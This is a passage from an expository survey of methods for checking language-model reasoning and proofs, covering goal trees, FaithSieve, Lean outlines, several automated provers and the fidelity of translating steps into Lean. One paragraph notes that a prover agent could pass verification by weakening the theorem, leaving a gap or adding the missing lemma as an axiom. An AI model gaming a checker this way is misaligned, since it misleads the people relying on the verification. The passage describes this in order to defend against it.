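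If the ship leaves on Thursday morning, the first leaf claim is false and the argument fails. Even so, the shipment may still reach Oslo on Friday if the crossing takes only a day.

The two examples differ in how far a check can go. The counterexample x = −3 proves that the first reduction is invalid. In the shipment example, the sum is right, but a strike at the Oslo port could make the conclusion false while both leaf claims stayed true. To prove the obligation, we would have to add a premise that the model never wrote down, that the arrival time is the departure time plus the length of the crossing.

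### Chains that run forwards and change course

Models rarely write in the order of a goal tree. In *Apriel-Reasoner*, Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to split a 15-billion-parameter model's reasoning on the 2025 AIME into labeled steps, before and after reinforcement learning. Reasoning backward from the desired result made up 1.0% of steps after training and roughly 0% before, and setting subgoals made up 1.4% and 0.5%. The model more often gave up on a line of attack (6.4% and 5.6%), and much more often repeated itself or wrote something that didn't advance the solution (14.2% and 21.4%).

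The transcript is therefore a record of a search that contains the argument. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,260 transcripts from five models into graphs that link each piece of text to the earlier pieces it draws on. One model averaged 456 pieces per transcript on AIME problems. Reasoning models often checked something they had just written, and most of their erroneous steps did not contribute to the final answer. A rule that fails the whole solution for a single bad step, like the product of step scores in *Right Is Not Enough*, would reject many of these transcripts for mistakes the model had already corrected.

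To recover the argument, we can start from the final answer, trace back the moves it depends on, and leave out the rest. Li and colleagues' results suggest that this loses little. They studied an 8-billion-parameter model's solutions to logic grids, an arithmetic game and planning problems, comparing solutions of the same length to the same kind of puzzle. The odds of a wrong answer were 2.9 times as high when the model had deduced something its earlier results didn't permit, but only 1.07 times as high when it had abandoned a line that could still have worked.

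Some dead ends have to be kept, however. If a model tries induction, gets stuck and switches to algebra, the induction attempt is an OR branch in an AND-OR tree, an alternative that can be deleted. But if the model splits a puzzle into two cases and shows that the first is impossible, that case is an AND branch, and the proof is incomplete without it.

The wording of a chain of thought doesn't reliably show whether the model dropped a line of reasoning too early or was right to drop it. Li and colleagues tested a method that looks for words such as "alternatively" to find lines dropped too early. In half of the places it picked out, the line was already a dead end.

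Reconstructing the tree introduces errors. The best model that Lee and colleagues tried matched human labels for the role of each piece with an F1 score of 0.865 (F1 accounts for both missed and false items, and 1 is perfect). For the links between pieces, the best score was 0.646. When people edited the automatic version, the agreement on links rose to 0.869, perhaps partly because editors leave doubtful cases alone. The links matter more than the roles here because they determine the context of each obligation, so a missing link makes a good step look unsupported.

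The alternative is to write the argument in checkable steps from the start. *LeanPRM* (2026) does this with proofs written as short Lean steps, each explained in ordinary language, but this approach doesn't help with a chain of thought that has already been written.

### How FaithSieve checks a proof

FaithSieve receives a problem and a numbered proof, and outputs either "correct" or the number of the first faulty step. It splits the proof, builds the tree and then estimates how suspicious each move is, because checking every move in Lean would take too much computation. It then examines the earliest suspicious move and up to six moves before it. On the olympiad proofs in its tests, 1,720 of 5,458 moves, a little under a third, became candidates for formal checking. In a separate audit of 25 faulty proofs, the selected moves included the first error in 23.

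For a selected move, FaithSieve writes the obligation and translates it into Lean. Before trying to prove the Lean statement, it has a language model judge whether the statement still means the same as the obligation. The fidelity score is

S = √(S_prem × S_conc) × S_hol

where every term lies between 0 and 1. S_prem measures how well the Lean statement keeps the premises and S_conc how well it keeps the conclusion. The judging model lists the items on each side, such as "x is positive", marks each from 0 (missing or changed) to 1 (same meaning), and takes the average. Because the formula multiplies the two, perfect premises can't make up for a conclusion that scores 0. S_hol averages five further marks:

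- whether the statement describes the same move;
- whether it concerns the same objects;
- whether the implication runs in the same direction;
- whether assumptions are still assumptions and conclusions still conclusions;
- whether it is a real mathematical statement and not a trivial one.

The x² example shows why direction needs its own score. Suppose the translator turns "it suffices to show x² = 9" into "if x = 3, then x² = 9". Every symbol is right and Lean will prove the statement immediately, but it is the converse of the obligation. If direction scored 0 and the other four aspects scored full marks, S_hol would still be 0.8. FaithSieve therefore also treats direction, roles and conclusion as critical, and rejects a statement that fails on any of them, whatever its total score. The system revises rejected statements and tries again.

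A statement that gets through goes to a prover with a ten-minute limit. The prover tries to prove the statement if the move looks sound, and tries to prove the negation or find a counterexample if the move looks suspicious. A simple calculator handles bare arithmetic such as 3 + 4 = 7. The verdict is "passed" if Lean accepts a proof of the statement, "refuted" if it accepts a proof of the negation or a counterexample, and "inconclusive" otherwise, including when time runs out.

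One of the refuted moves came from a problem about a quadratic. The proof correctly reached 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14, but then concluded that a = 4/3. Lean proved that a is not 4/3 under those assumptions. Adding twice the second equation to the first gives 30a = 48, so a is 8/5. In their explanation of the example, Wang and colleagues write 24 instead of 48 and get 4/5. This error doesn't affect the Lean theorem, which only rules out 4/3.

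At the end, FaithSieve maps the verdicts back to the numbered steps and reports the earliest step with reliable evidence against it. If there is none, a language model reads all the evidence and decides. An answer of "correct" therefore means that the system found no convincing error, not that Lean has checked the proof.

### What the results show

Wang and colleagues tested the system on 350 olympiad-style problems in algebra and number theory, and on 200 university problems based on well-known textbooks. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote the proofs. Its instructions were to solve the problems properly, so its mistakes arose naturally. Doctoral students in mathematics then marked the first error, if any, in each proof. They found errors in 197 of the olympiad proofs and 70 of the university ones.

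The main measure is exact accuracy, the share of proofs for which the system gives exactly the right answer, including the right step. With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, FaithSieve reached 81.43% on the olympiad set. GPT-5.4 on its own, reading the whole proof and answering in one go, reached 72.29%. On the university set the figures were 84.5% and 75.0%. Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed on the olympiad set:

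| Version | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 81.43% | 74.00% |
| Model reads the whole proof unaided | 72.29% | 53.71% |
| Tree of goals, without separate checks of the moves | 75.71% | 65.71% |
| Single moves checked in prose, without Lean or the calculator | 73.43% | 71.14% |
| Full checks, but on the original large steps | 60.86% | 62.29% |
| Full checks, with the fidelity test off or loosened | 70.86% | 70.86% |

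With GPT-5.4, using Lean on the original large steps lowered accuracy to more than 11 points below that of the unaided model. Without a strict fidelity test, the system did about as well as the unaided model (it got 248 proofs right, against 253). Formal checking helped only when the statements were both small and reasonably faithful, as we would expect from the backward model.

The two underlying models benefited from different parts of the method. For GPT-5.4, checking single moves in prose gained only 4 proofs over reading the whole proof, and adding formal checks gained another 28. For the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, checking single moves gained 61 proofs and adding formal checks only 10 more. A strong model may already go through a proof move by move as it reads, so dividing the proof adds little.

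FaithSieve achieved its headline improvement without catching more faulty proofs than the unaided GPT-5.4. On the olympiad set, each caught 189 of the 197 faulty proofs. FaithSieve got 32 more answers exactly right because it wrongly flagged 14 of the 153 correct proofs, compared with 33 for GPT-5.4, and named the right step in 13 more of the faulty ones. On the university set, FaithSieve caught 64 of the 70 faulty proofs and GPT-5.4 caught 66, but FaithSieve again raised fewer false alarms (9 against 22).

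That is useful to someone who has to repair a proof or whose checker rejects good work, but not to someone who mainly wants to stop bad reasoning from getting through. False alarms are a common problem with this kind of tool. *LeanSide* (2026), which checks people's proofs step by step in Lean, wrongly marked 11 of 56 fully correct proofs as containing an error.

The fidelity test is also weaker than its effect in the table suggests. Two experts reviewed 135 of the Lean statements and judged 20 unfaithful, 13 of which the test had accepted. About 89% of the statements it accepted were faithful, compared with 85% of all the statements reviewed. It's hard to see how a test that misses so many unfaithful statements could raise accuracy by more than ten points. But with only 20 unfaithful statements in the sample, the audit may be too small to give a good estimate.

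With GPT-5.4, FaithSieve used about 125,000 tokens per problem in one test, 137 times as many as the unaided model. Wang and colleagues checked whether the extra tokens alone explained the gain, using Qwen3.5-9B and 200 reasoning problems from an older benchmark. FaithSieve scored 61.0%. A vote among 241 separate readings by the same model, using about as many tokens, scored 51.0%, and the best system that used many tokens without Lean scored 55.5%. They didn't run the same comparison with GPT-5.4 at FaithSieve's full token use, but a vote among five readings raised GPT-5.4's score on the university set only from 75% to 76%.

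The evidence comes from a favourable part of mathematics. Proofs in algebra and number theory break into steps that are fairly easy to state in Lean. Among the university subjects, FaithSieve got every linear algebra proof right but only 60% of those in convex analysis. Neither set is designed to cover geometry or combinatorics, where much of the difficulty lies in describing the diagram or the objects being counted. GPT-4o's mistakes may also be easier to find than those of the models that have replaced it.

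## Checking a plan before its parts are proved

FaithSieve starts from a finished proof, but we can check the obligation of a backward step before anyone has proved its subgoals. Without calling the port or the carrier, we can reject the version of the shipment plan in which the ship leaves by Thursday, because it allows an arrival on Saturday. If the model changes Thursday to Wednesday, the plan passes, and it is then worth finding out when the ship left.

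This early check is probably the most useful part of backward proof for a checker. Proving the subgoals, or gathering evidence for them, usually takes the most work, and that work is wasted if the plan has a gap.

### A Lean outline with two gaps

Lean users can write a plan as an outline with the placeholder `sorry`, which makes Lean accept a claim without proof. This outline is for the theorem that 6 divides the product of any three consecutive whole numbers, such as 4 × 5 × 6 = 120:

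```
theorem six_divides (n : Nat) : 6 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by
  have h2 : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by sorry
  have h3 : 3 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by sorry
  omega
```

The symbol ∣ means "divides", and `have` introduces a lemma, like Rocq's `assert`. The last line, `omega`, is a tactic for whole-number arithmetic. It treats the product as a single unknown number m and proves that if 2 and 3 both divide m, then 6 divides m.

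Lean compiles the outline, with a warning that it uses the placeholder `sorry`. Both lemmas are still unproved, but the step from them to the theorem is complete. We could state that step as a separate theorem, "if 2 divides m and 3 divides m, then 6 divides m", and prove it in Lean without `sorry`.

If we delete the line for h3, `omega` fails and Lean reports an error, because a number divisible by 2, such as 4, may not be divisible by 6. Lean therefore detects a missing lemma at once, but not a false one. If we remove the factor n + 2 everywhere, the outline still compiles, although its second lemma is now that 3 divides n × (n + 1). Both the lemma and the theorem are false for n = 1, where the product is 2.

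Where the placeholder goes also matters. If `sorry` replaced `omega`, the outline would compile whatever the lemmas were. The outline prompt in *DreamProver* (2026) therefore requires `sorry` for every subgoal and forbids it for the main goal.

Two kinds of useless plan also pass. One has a single lemma, the theorem itself. Every Isabelle proof starts this way, with the true but unhelpful theorem C ⇒ C. The other has a false lemma such as 0 = 1, from which anything follows. In both plans the lemmas imply the theorem, so Lean correctly accepts them, but neither plan brings a proof any closer. Anyone who builds a prover on outlines needs another way to judge the lemmas.

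### How provers use outlines

In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) divided the work between a large model and a small one. General models like DeepSeek-V3, the large one, struggled to write complete Lean proofs, so the researchers asked it only for an explanation in ordinary language and an outline made of `have` lines ending in `sorry`. A model about a hundredth of the size then tried to fill each gap and could assume the earlier lemmas. In the outline above, for example, it could use h2 to prove h3. Once it had filled every gap, assembling the complete proof was automatic.

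They also used the outlines to train a new model. They picked hard problems that the small model couldn't prove in one go, though it had proved all their subgoals, and attached each finished proof to DeepSeek-V3's reasoning. A few hundred of these examples, followed by reinforcement learning, produced a model that solved 88.9% of the test problems in miniF2F, a collection of mostly school contest mathematics, with up to 8,192 attempts at each. It solved only 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, which come from the Putnam, a North American contest for undergraduates.

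In *Seed-Prover 1.5*, Chen, Chen and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) trained a separate model to write the outlines. Lean already guarantees that the lemmas suffice to prove the theorem, so the training could aim for lemmas that were all true, with the hardest one strictly easier than the theorem. The model received a reward of +1 if its outline had at least three lemmas, Lean accepted it, and a judging model scored its quality at 0.7 or higher. Otherwise the reward was −1. The whole outline failed if a language model found any lemma to be false.

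Seed-Prover 1.5 then tries to prove or disprove each lemma. If it disproves one, it changes the outline. If it can do neither, it treats the lemma as a new theorem and writes an outline for it. The part that writes Lean proofs solved 359 of 660 PutnamBench problems by itself, and the whole system solved 580. Outlines alone can't explain the increase, because the whole system also wrote proofs in ordinary language first and searched for up to 53 hours.

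*LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Google that uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model with no special training for Lean. The system first tries to prove a goal directly. If that fails, it writes an outline in which only the new lemmas may contain `sorry`. When Lean accepts the outline, the system adds it to an AND-OR graph of goals and outlines. Several outlines can share a lemma, so the system has to prove it only once. Sharing could also make two lemmas depend on each other, so the system checks for loops before it adds anything to the graph.

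LEAP also has a language model review whether each outline's lemmas are relevant, easier than the goal and likely to lead to a proof. Kung and colleagues warn that without this review, the search can keep expanding outlines whose lemmas are no simpler than the original goal. *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) includes a prompt for a similar review before any Lean outline exists. The reviewer estimates how hard each step will be to write in Lean, since even a step with easy mathematics can be very hard to write.

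Gemini 3.1 Pro alone solved none of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, with 128 attempts at each, but LEAP solved all 12. On a new set of olympiad-style problems, LEAP solved 83.3% of the easier half and 56.7% of the harder half, compared with 20.0% and 3.3% for Gemini alone. Giving Gemini a correct proof in ordinary language to translate into Lean didn't raise the number it solved. Its main difficulty seems to have been writing a long Lean proof without a mistake, and an outline breaks that task into shorter ones. LEAP also received error messages from Lean and could try again, so these results don't isolate the effect of the outlines.

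When Seed-Prover 1.5 and LEAP can't prove a lemma, they divide it further. *Goedel-Architect* (2026) instead plans the whole proof as a network of definitions and lemmas and revises that plan when lemmas fail, on the grounds that repeated division can leave a prover stuck in a hopeless strategy. Li, Zhu and Ren (2026), in *MerLean-Prover*, also revise the plan, and their system solved all 12 of the 2025 Putnam problems too.

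The strongest provers of 2026 have solved almost all of PutnamBench. One of them, Aleph, writes proofs that contain about 18 lemmas on average and cost about $74 each, according to Logical Intelligence's product page, *Aleph prover*. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes another, EasyProver from Amazon Web Services, which is built around the general model Claude Fable 5. An EasyProver agent can hand a lemma to another agent, which can divide it again, and the hardest proofs used more than 300 agents. EasyProver also solved all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad.

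| Prover | Date | PutnamBench problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (Ren and colleagues) | April 2025 | 49 of 658 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 (Chen and colleagues) | December 2025 | 580 of 660 |
| *Goedel-Architect* | June 2026 | 597 of 672 |
| Aleph (Logical Intelligence) | August 2026 | 672 of 672 |
| EasyProver (Ganguly and colleagues) | October 2026 | 669 of 672 |

The underlying models improved a great deal over the same period, so the table doesn't measure what planning adds. AI can also prove more in Lean than contest problems. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean, made with Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the next day that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis.

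Even the strongest provers can choose a bad plan. Ganguly and colleagues point out that Lean checks each step immediately, but the harm from dividing a problem badly may become visible only many steps later. Their EasyProver accepts a proof only if the theorem is unchanged, the file contains no `sorry`, and the proof uses only axioms from a fixed list. Otherwise an agent could pass the check by weakening the theorem, leaving a gap or adding the missing lemma as an axiom.

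### A sound step and a finished proof

In the divisibility outline, the step from h2 and h3 to the theorem is sound even if nobody ever proves h3. Kim and Yun (2026) used this distinction between a sound step and a complete proof to train models in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*. They count a tactic as a verified step if Lean runs it without an error, even if the whole proof fails because goals remain open or a later tactic causes an error.

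In this method, each tactic in a complete proof scores 1. In a failed proof, the first error and every tactic after it score −0.1. The tactics before the error score −0.05, so the model is penalized even for sound steps, but half as much as for a mistake.

One of the models they started from solved 56.7% of the miniF2F test problems with 64 attempts at each. Further training had these effects:

| What the training rewarded | miniF2F problems solved |
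|---|---|
| Complete proofs only | 57.9% |
| Sound steps only | 56.8% |
| Both | 59.2% |

The gains are small, and on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate textbook problems, the combined method made no real difference (19.1% before and 19.0% after). But it makes sense that rewarding sound steps alone achieved almost nothing, because a model can keep making sound steps without getting closer to a proof, for example by adding true facts it never uses.

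Kim and Yun's rule about the first error is stricter than logic requires. If a model's proof of h2 fails, its proof of h3 may still be correct, as long as it doesn't use h2. They mark down everything after the error because a model bases each token on the ones before it, so the error influences the later steps. Dropping the rule lowered the miniF2F result to 58.2%, which is some evidence that it helps in training. Someone checking a chain of thought has no reason to adopt it, because an error in a tree of goals undermines only the steps that depend on it.

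### Subgoals in ordinary language

Lean can check an outline because every lemma is a formula. Kazemi, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *LAMBADA*, tried the same backward search on English sentences. LAMBADA receives a list of facts, a list of rules of the form "if P then Q", and a goal to prove or disprove. A short program runs the search and calls a language model for four jobs:

- **Fact check:** decide whether one of the facts settles the goal.
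- **Rule selection:** find the rules whose conclusion matches the goal.
- **Goal decomposition:** turn the conditions of a rule into subgoals.
- **Sign agreement:** decide whether the rule's conclusion affirms the goal or denies it.

One of the rules is "Rough, cold people are blue". If the goal is "Eric is blue", the rule gives the subgoals "Eric is rough" and "Eric is cold". The program repeats the procedure on each subgoal, down to a fixed depth, and must prove both. If every rule fails, it returns "unknown" instead of "false", which is correct because a failed search doesn't refute a goal.

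The subgoals are sufficient here because the rule is one of the premises, but only if the language model has chosen a rule that matches and copied all its conditions. If it leaves out "cold", the program will conclude that Eric is blue because he is rough, and there is no kernel to reject the step. Rule selection was the least accurate of the four jobs, followed by goal decomposition.

LAMBADA still did much better than a chain of thought from the same model, PaLM 540B. On the hardest version of one test, which included goals that the facts and rules didn't settle, its accuracy was 44% higher in relative terms. Kazemi and colleagues also read 50 chains of thought that had led to right answers on problems needing up to five steps. Only 28% were correct proofs, and the most common fault was an invented fact or rule. LAMBADA's proofs were mostly correct. However, LAMBADA only works when every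 rule is in the prompt and has the form "if P then Q".

Most problems don't come with a list of rules, so a model has to invent the subgoals. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*, have a model divide a task into smaller and smaller subgoals while a second search looks for solutions. Each goal g has a test V(g), which gives a candidate solution a mark between 0 and 1. If g has subgoals, the candidate's score is

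s(g) = α × V(g) + (1 − α) × (average of s over the subgoals of g)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the goal's own test counts. A candidate that passes the goal's own test completely scores 1, whatever happened to the subgoals.

The formula does not require the subgoals to be sufficient. The bad plan for the shipment has two subgoals, departure by Thursday and a crossing of at most two days. If α is 0.5, a schedule that meets both subgoals but reaches Oslo on Saturday gets 0 for the goal and 1 for each subgoal, so it scores 0.5. That may be harmless during a search, since a schedule that arrives on Friday will still score 1 and rank above it. The bad subgoals waste time, much as a bad tactic does in LCF.

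The protection depends entirely on the test for the main goal. In some of their experiments, on mathematics and programming, Xu and colleagues had no such test for the model to use, so the model wrote its own. If a model checked only the departure day and the length of the crossing in the Oslo schedule, a schedule with a Saturday arrival would still get full marks. An average score is also the wrong standard for a proof, because solving nine of ten subgoals leaves the main goal unproved.

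The subgoals did help guide the search. When correct answers were available during training, the method raised a small model's accuracy from 4.01% to 9.08% on questions that draw on several documents, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 2.11%. The method lost its advantage on logic puzzles when Xu and colleagues removed the subgoals. The gains over other methods were smaller when the model had to write its own test. On AIME problems, a 14-billion-parameter model reached 49.4% with the method, compared with 46.7% for a majority vote among its answers, and a 4-billion-parameter model did no better than it did with another search method.

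### Asking for a plan

One objection is that models don't plan backwards unless someone makes them. Backward reasoning made up only about 1% of the steps in the transcripts that Pardinas and colleagues studied. In *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) classed chain-of-thought prompting as forward reasoning, although they thought backward reasoning was more efficient because it has fewer possibilities to search. The goals and subgoals that a checker expects may therefore be missing from what the model wrote.

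But the checker can ask for an outline, and DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote usable ones without special training for the task. *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (2026) uses a prompt that tells a model to break a theorem into lemmas, list everything each lemma assumes, explain how the lemmas combine, and make the combining step as trivial as possible. Keeping that step trivial is also a good rule for prose, because we want to check it first.

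Asking a model to reason in reverse order isn't enough. Kazemi and colleagues also gave PaLM example chains of thought that ran from the goal back to the facts, without LAMBADA's program or its four separate jobs. The answers were about as accurate as with forward examples, but the proofs were much worse. LAMBADA did better because a program outside the model kept track of the subgoals and required a proof of each one.

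Models also depart from their own plans. Ren and colleagues found during training that the finished proofs often didn't follow the lemmas in the model's chain of thought. They added a penalty for leaving lemmas out, and accuracy improved, especially on theorems that needed many steps. In Lean, departing from the plan can't get a false theorem accepted, because the kernel checks the finished proof.

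In prose, a claim can drift between the plan and its proof, which can undo the check. Suppose we approve a model's plan to show that the ship left by Wednesday. The model then produces a port log recording a departure on Thursday morning and describes the departure as confirmed. The plan was sufficient and the log is genuine, but somebody still has to notice that the log supports a different claim from the one in the plan.

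## Whether the formal statement says what the step said

A Lean proof can be correct and still mislead us, because the statement it proves may differ from the claim we wanted to check.

Lean can't check an English sentence, so a person or program must first translate it into a formal statement. Researchers call this autoformalization when a program does it. Lean's kernel checks the proof only against the formal statement. It doesn't check translation fidelity, which is whether the formal statement means the same as the sentence.

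### How a translation drifts

A small change of meaning can turn a false step into a true theorem, or a true step into a false statement.

| What changed | The step | The formal statement |
|---|---|---|
| An assumption disappeared | x is positive and x² = 9, so x = 3 (true) | If x² = 9, then x = 3 (false) |
| The implication was reversed | n is even, so 4 divides n (false) | If 4 divides n, then n is even (true) |
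| "Every" became "some" | n² + n + 41 is prime for every n (false: n = 40 gives 41²) | n² + n + 41 is prime for some n (true: n = 0 gives 41) |
| The premise became impossible | 2x = 5, so x = 7 (false) | For every whole number x, if 2x = 5, then x = 7 (true) |

No whole number satisfies 2x = 5, so the premise in the last row is never true and Lean will accept any conclusion.

Drift is harder to spot when one word has two meanings. Take the shipment that leaves Rotterdam by Wednesday, crosses in at most two days and reaches Oslo by Friday. If we number the days from Monday, the step is easy to state in Lean:

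```
theorem oslo (depart crossing : Nat)
    (h1 : depart ≤ 3) (h2 : crossing ≤ 2) :
    depart + crossing ≤ 5 := by omega
```

Lean accepts this. But suppose "by Wednesday" meant any time on Wednesday, while the customer's "by Friday" means before the warehouse opens at 8 a.m. that day. A ship that leaves at 8 p.m. on Wednesday and takes 48 hours arrives twelve hours too late. Both premises and the theorem are true, but the conclusion is false in the customer's sense. Formalizing the times as whole days removed the difference between the two meanings of "by".

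Mathematical symbols can be ambiguous too. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* that 1/3 in Lean is a third if the numbers are real but 0 if they are natural numbers. Lean treats plain numerals as natural numbers by default, so a translator that doesn't specify the type may get the wrong one.

### Wrong steps that become right ones

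A translator can turn a correct step into a false statement, which *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi et al., 2026) calls "error induction". This causes a false alarm that somebody may investigate. A translator can also turn a wrong step into a true statement, which the paper calls "silent correction", and the mistake then passes with a formal proof attached.

They found a way to detect both error induction and silent correction without asking anyone to interpret the Lean statements. They took reasoning steps that people had marked as valid and altered each one so that it should no longer be valid. Translators then put both versions into Lean, and a prover tried to prove or refute each translation. If the prover refutes the translation of a valid step, that indicates error induction. If it proves the translation of an altered step, that indicates silent correction.

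All four specialised translators tested often corrected errors silently. Those that did best on valid steps were also the most likely to repair broken ones. Four general models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, did this much less often. Earlier tests may have missed the problem because most use only correct inputs, which leave nothing to repair.

In one example, a step relied on the equation 3ˣ = 5, and the altered version replaced the original's 45 with 51. A translator called Kimina correctly made x a real number when it translated the original, but made x a natural number when it translated the altered version. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the wrong conclusion became provable.

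The method can show that a translator is unfaithful but not that it is faithful. Cornish and colleagues note that a translator would get a perfect score if it wrote 0 = 0 for every valid step and 0 = 1 for every invalid one.

The same imbalance appears with mistakes people make naturally. *LeanSide* describes a trial with linear algebra students in which experts judged that the system had changed the meaning of 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). A test on correct proofs alone would have greatly underestimated how often the system distorts incorrect steps, which matter most.

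One common cause, behind 12 of these cases, was that the translation had to compile. A student might leave out a transpose, the operation that swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and so multiply two matrices whose dimensions don't match. Lean rejects such a product before any attempt at a proof. The translator was told to keep the student's meaning even when it was wrong, but it also had to retry until Lean accepted the statement. Putting the transpose back made the statement compile but also removed the student's mistake.

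### Treating the verdict as a clue

One response is to accept that translations are unreliable and treat Lean's result as evidence instead of proof. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, give each step of a solution one of four verdicts:

- the step needs no check, for example because it only repeats something;
- the translation failed;
- the translation worked and the prover proved the statement;
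- the translation worked but the prover didn't prove the statement.

The last verdict is ambiguous because the step may be wrong, the translation may be wrong, or the prover may have failed to find a proof that exists in its 16 attempts (it proved 81% of a collection of 30,809 such statements). Safe therefore doesn't reject a solution for one unproved step. A very small neural network, trained on solutions with known answers, uses the sequence of verdicts to estimate whether the final answer is right. Safe then combines this estimate with the score from a process reward model.

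Liu and colleagues used the combined score to choose the best of five solutions. On 500 competition problems, Llama 3.1 gave the right answer 49.1% of the time with a single solution. Choosing among five with the best existing scoring model raised this to 58.1%, and choosing with Safe raised it to 60.0%. Choosing with the Lean verdicts alone gave 55.1%.

The verdicts are useful, but they no longer guarantee anything. Safe uses Lean to check that a statement compiles, but doesn't separately test whether it means the same as the step. A step whose error is silently corrected in the formal statement gets the same "proved" verdict as a sound one. The network receives only the verdicts, so it can't distinguish the two.

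### Translating back

*HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adds a check that the formal statement means the same as the original step. A model working on a problem can pause to have an important step checked. Another model translates the step into Lean. If the result compiles, the system translates it back into ordinary language, and a language model judges whether it is equivalent to the original step. If a translation fails, the system tries again, up to four attempts in all. A prover then tries to prove both the statement and its negation, so HERMES can show that a step is false, rather than only fail to prove it. HERMES stores the steps that pass in a memory, and later translations can use them as assumptions.

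DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 50% of the 2025 AIME problems correctly by itself and 70% with HERMES. Translation seems to have been the bottleneck. Another test used harder problems, a slightly older model and four proof attempts per statement. Allowing four translation attempts instead of one raised accuracy on that test from 16.6% to 30.3%. Raising the number of proof attempts from four to sixteen then added only 1.5 points.

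Even so, people who audited a sample of translated steps judged only 86% faithful on the easier problems and 80% on the AIME. Translating the Lean statement back into ordinary language can hide a change as well as reveal it. If the Lean statement makes x a natural number but the back-translation just says "if 3ˣ = 5", the back-translation matches the original step and the error is hidden.

### Translating what surrounds the step

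Wang, Yang and colleagues translate the proof state before and after each step, instead of the step itself. If the assumptions change from Γ to Γ′ and the claim changes from G to G′, Lean has to prove that

Γ → (Γ′ → G′) → G

In words, given the old assumptions, if the new claim follows from the new assumptions, then the old claim holds. This is the obligation of a backward step, and it covers changes to the context and to the claim at once. Take the step "since x is positive, it suffices to show x² = 9", where the only assumption is 2x² = 18 and the claim is x = 3. FaithSieve gives this step two obligations, but here there is only one:

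if 2x² = 18, and x > 0 implies x² = 9, then x = 3

It fails for x = −3, so Lean exposes the unproved claim that x is positive. Lean can catch such gaps only if the translated states are correct. GPT-4o judges whether they fit the original proof, and Lean checks their syntax. On a benchmark of 100 problems, mostly from Lean's mathematical library, a small model trained for the task produced an acceptable chain of states 32% of the time on its first try and 53% of the time within five tries.

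For this system, however, proving the theorem takes priority over following the original argument. If it can't reach the intended next state, it drops that state and tries to finish the proof any way it can. It also rewrites human arguments to suit Lean. For example, one problem is to prove that amc + am + mc + ac is at most 112 when a, m and c are natural numbers that sum to 12. The human proof uses a general inequality about averages, while the Lean proof checks every combination of values.

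These choices helped the system prove 69.2% of the miniF2F test problems, and they are sensible if we only want to know whether the theorem is true. But the finished proof may use a different argument from the writer's, so these choices don't help us check whether the writer's argument was sound.

### Leaving less to translate

A model could also write its reasoning in a form that needs little translation. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) first tried having a model with 7 billion parameters solve logic puzzles and write a Lean proof straight after its ordinary reasoning. The full reward required a correct answer and verified steps, and the model earned it on 13.77% of one test set and 4.35% of a harder one. When its Lean code compiled, the proof was often a single command such as `simp`,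 which tells Lean to simplify the claim automatically. Such a proof can be valid without showing whether the model's own steps were valid.

In the PRoSFI method, the model reasons as usual and then lists its steps. Each entry contains one new formula, the rule used to derive it, and the few earlier lines it depends on. A program turns each entry into a small theorem, which an automatic prover tries to prove. The model doesn't have to write a Lean proof, and a one-line `simp` can't skip over its argument because each theorem covers only one step.

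| Training | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 91.3% / 87.0% | 22.0% / 11.9% |
| Full Lean proofs | 92.3% / 83.2% | 33.1% / 10.5% |
| PRoSFI | 93.0% / 91.9% | 76.1% / 56.1% |

The first figure in each cell is for the ordinary test set and the second for the harder one. The number of right answers barely changed, but PRoSFI more than tripled the share with sound reasoning on both sets.

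Formal symbols also stop a model from treating words with similar meanings as interchangeable. One model, trained only on its answers, went from "community-oriented" to "not self-centered" to "selfless", as if these were the same. In a formal list, "selfless" is a separate symbol, so a step that introduces it has to follow from a premise about it.

The puzzles made this much easier than usual because every premise came with a formal version. The list of steps can also differ from the prose above it. Chen, Zhou and Zhang acknowledge that the extracted formulas may not cover the whole argument, so they had another language model read the prose to measure soundness. They checked 20 of its judgments by hand and found it accurate, if slightly too strict.

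### Asking the author

LeanSide lets the student who wrote a step judge its translation into Lean. It translates each Lean statement back into ordinary language and shows the result beside the student's words. The model that translates back isn't given the student's proof, so it can't copy what the student wrote. Before handing in the work, the student has to click "this is what I meant" or "not what I meant" for every step.

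The students were fairly good at this, agreeing with the experts on 87% of the faithful steps and 83% of the unfaithful ones. Silent correction even helped in 11 rounds of revision, when students found a mistake by noticing that the approved statement differed from what they had written. But in three cases they missed a change of meaning and wasted effort, usually because the system had proved the altered statement and marked the step green. They looked most closely at steps with error messages, so the green mark drew their attention away from the altered statement.

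A student who wrote a reasoning step can check whether its formal statement matches what she meant. When a language model wrote the step, we can ask that model or another one to check, but then we are again relying on a model's judgment, which Lean was supposed to let us avoid.

### The judge returns with an easier question

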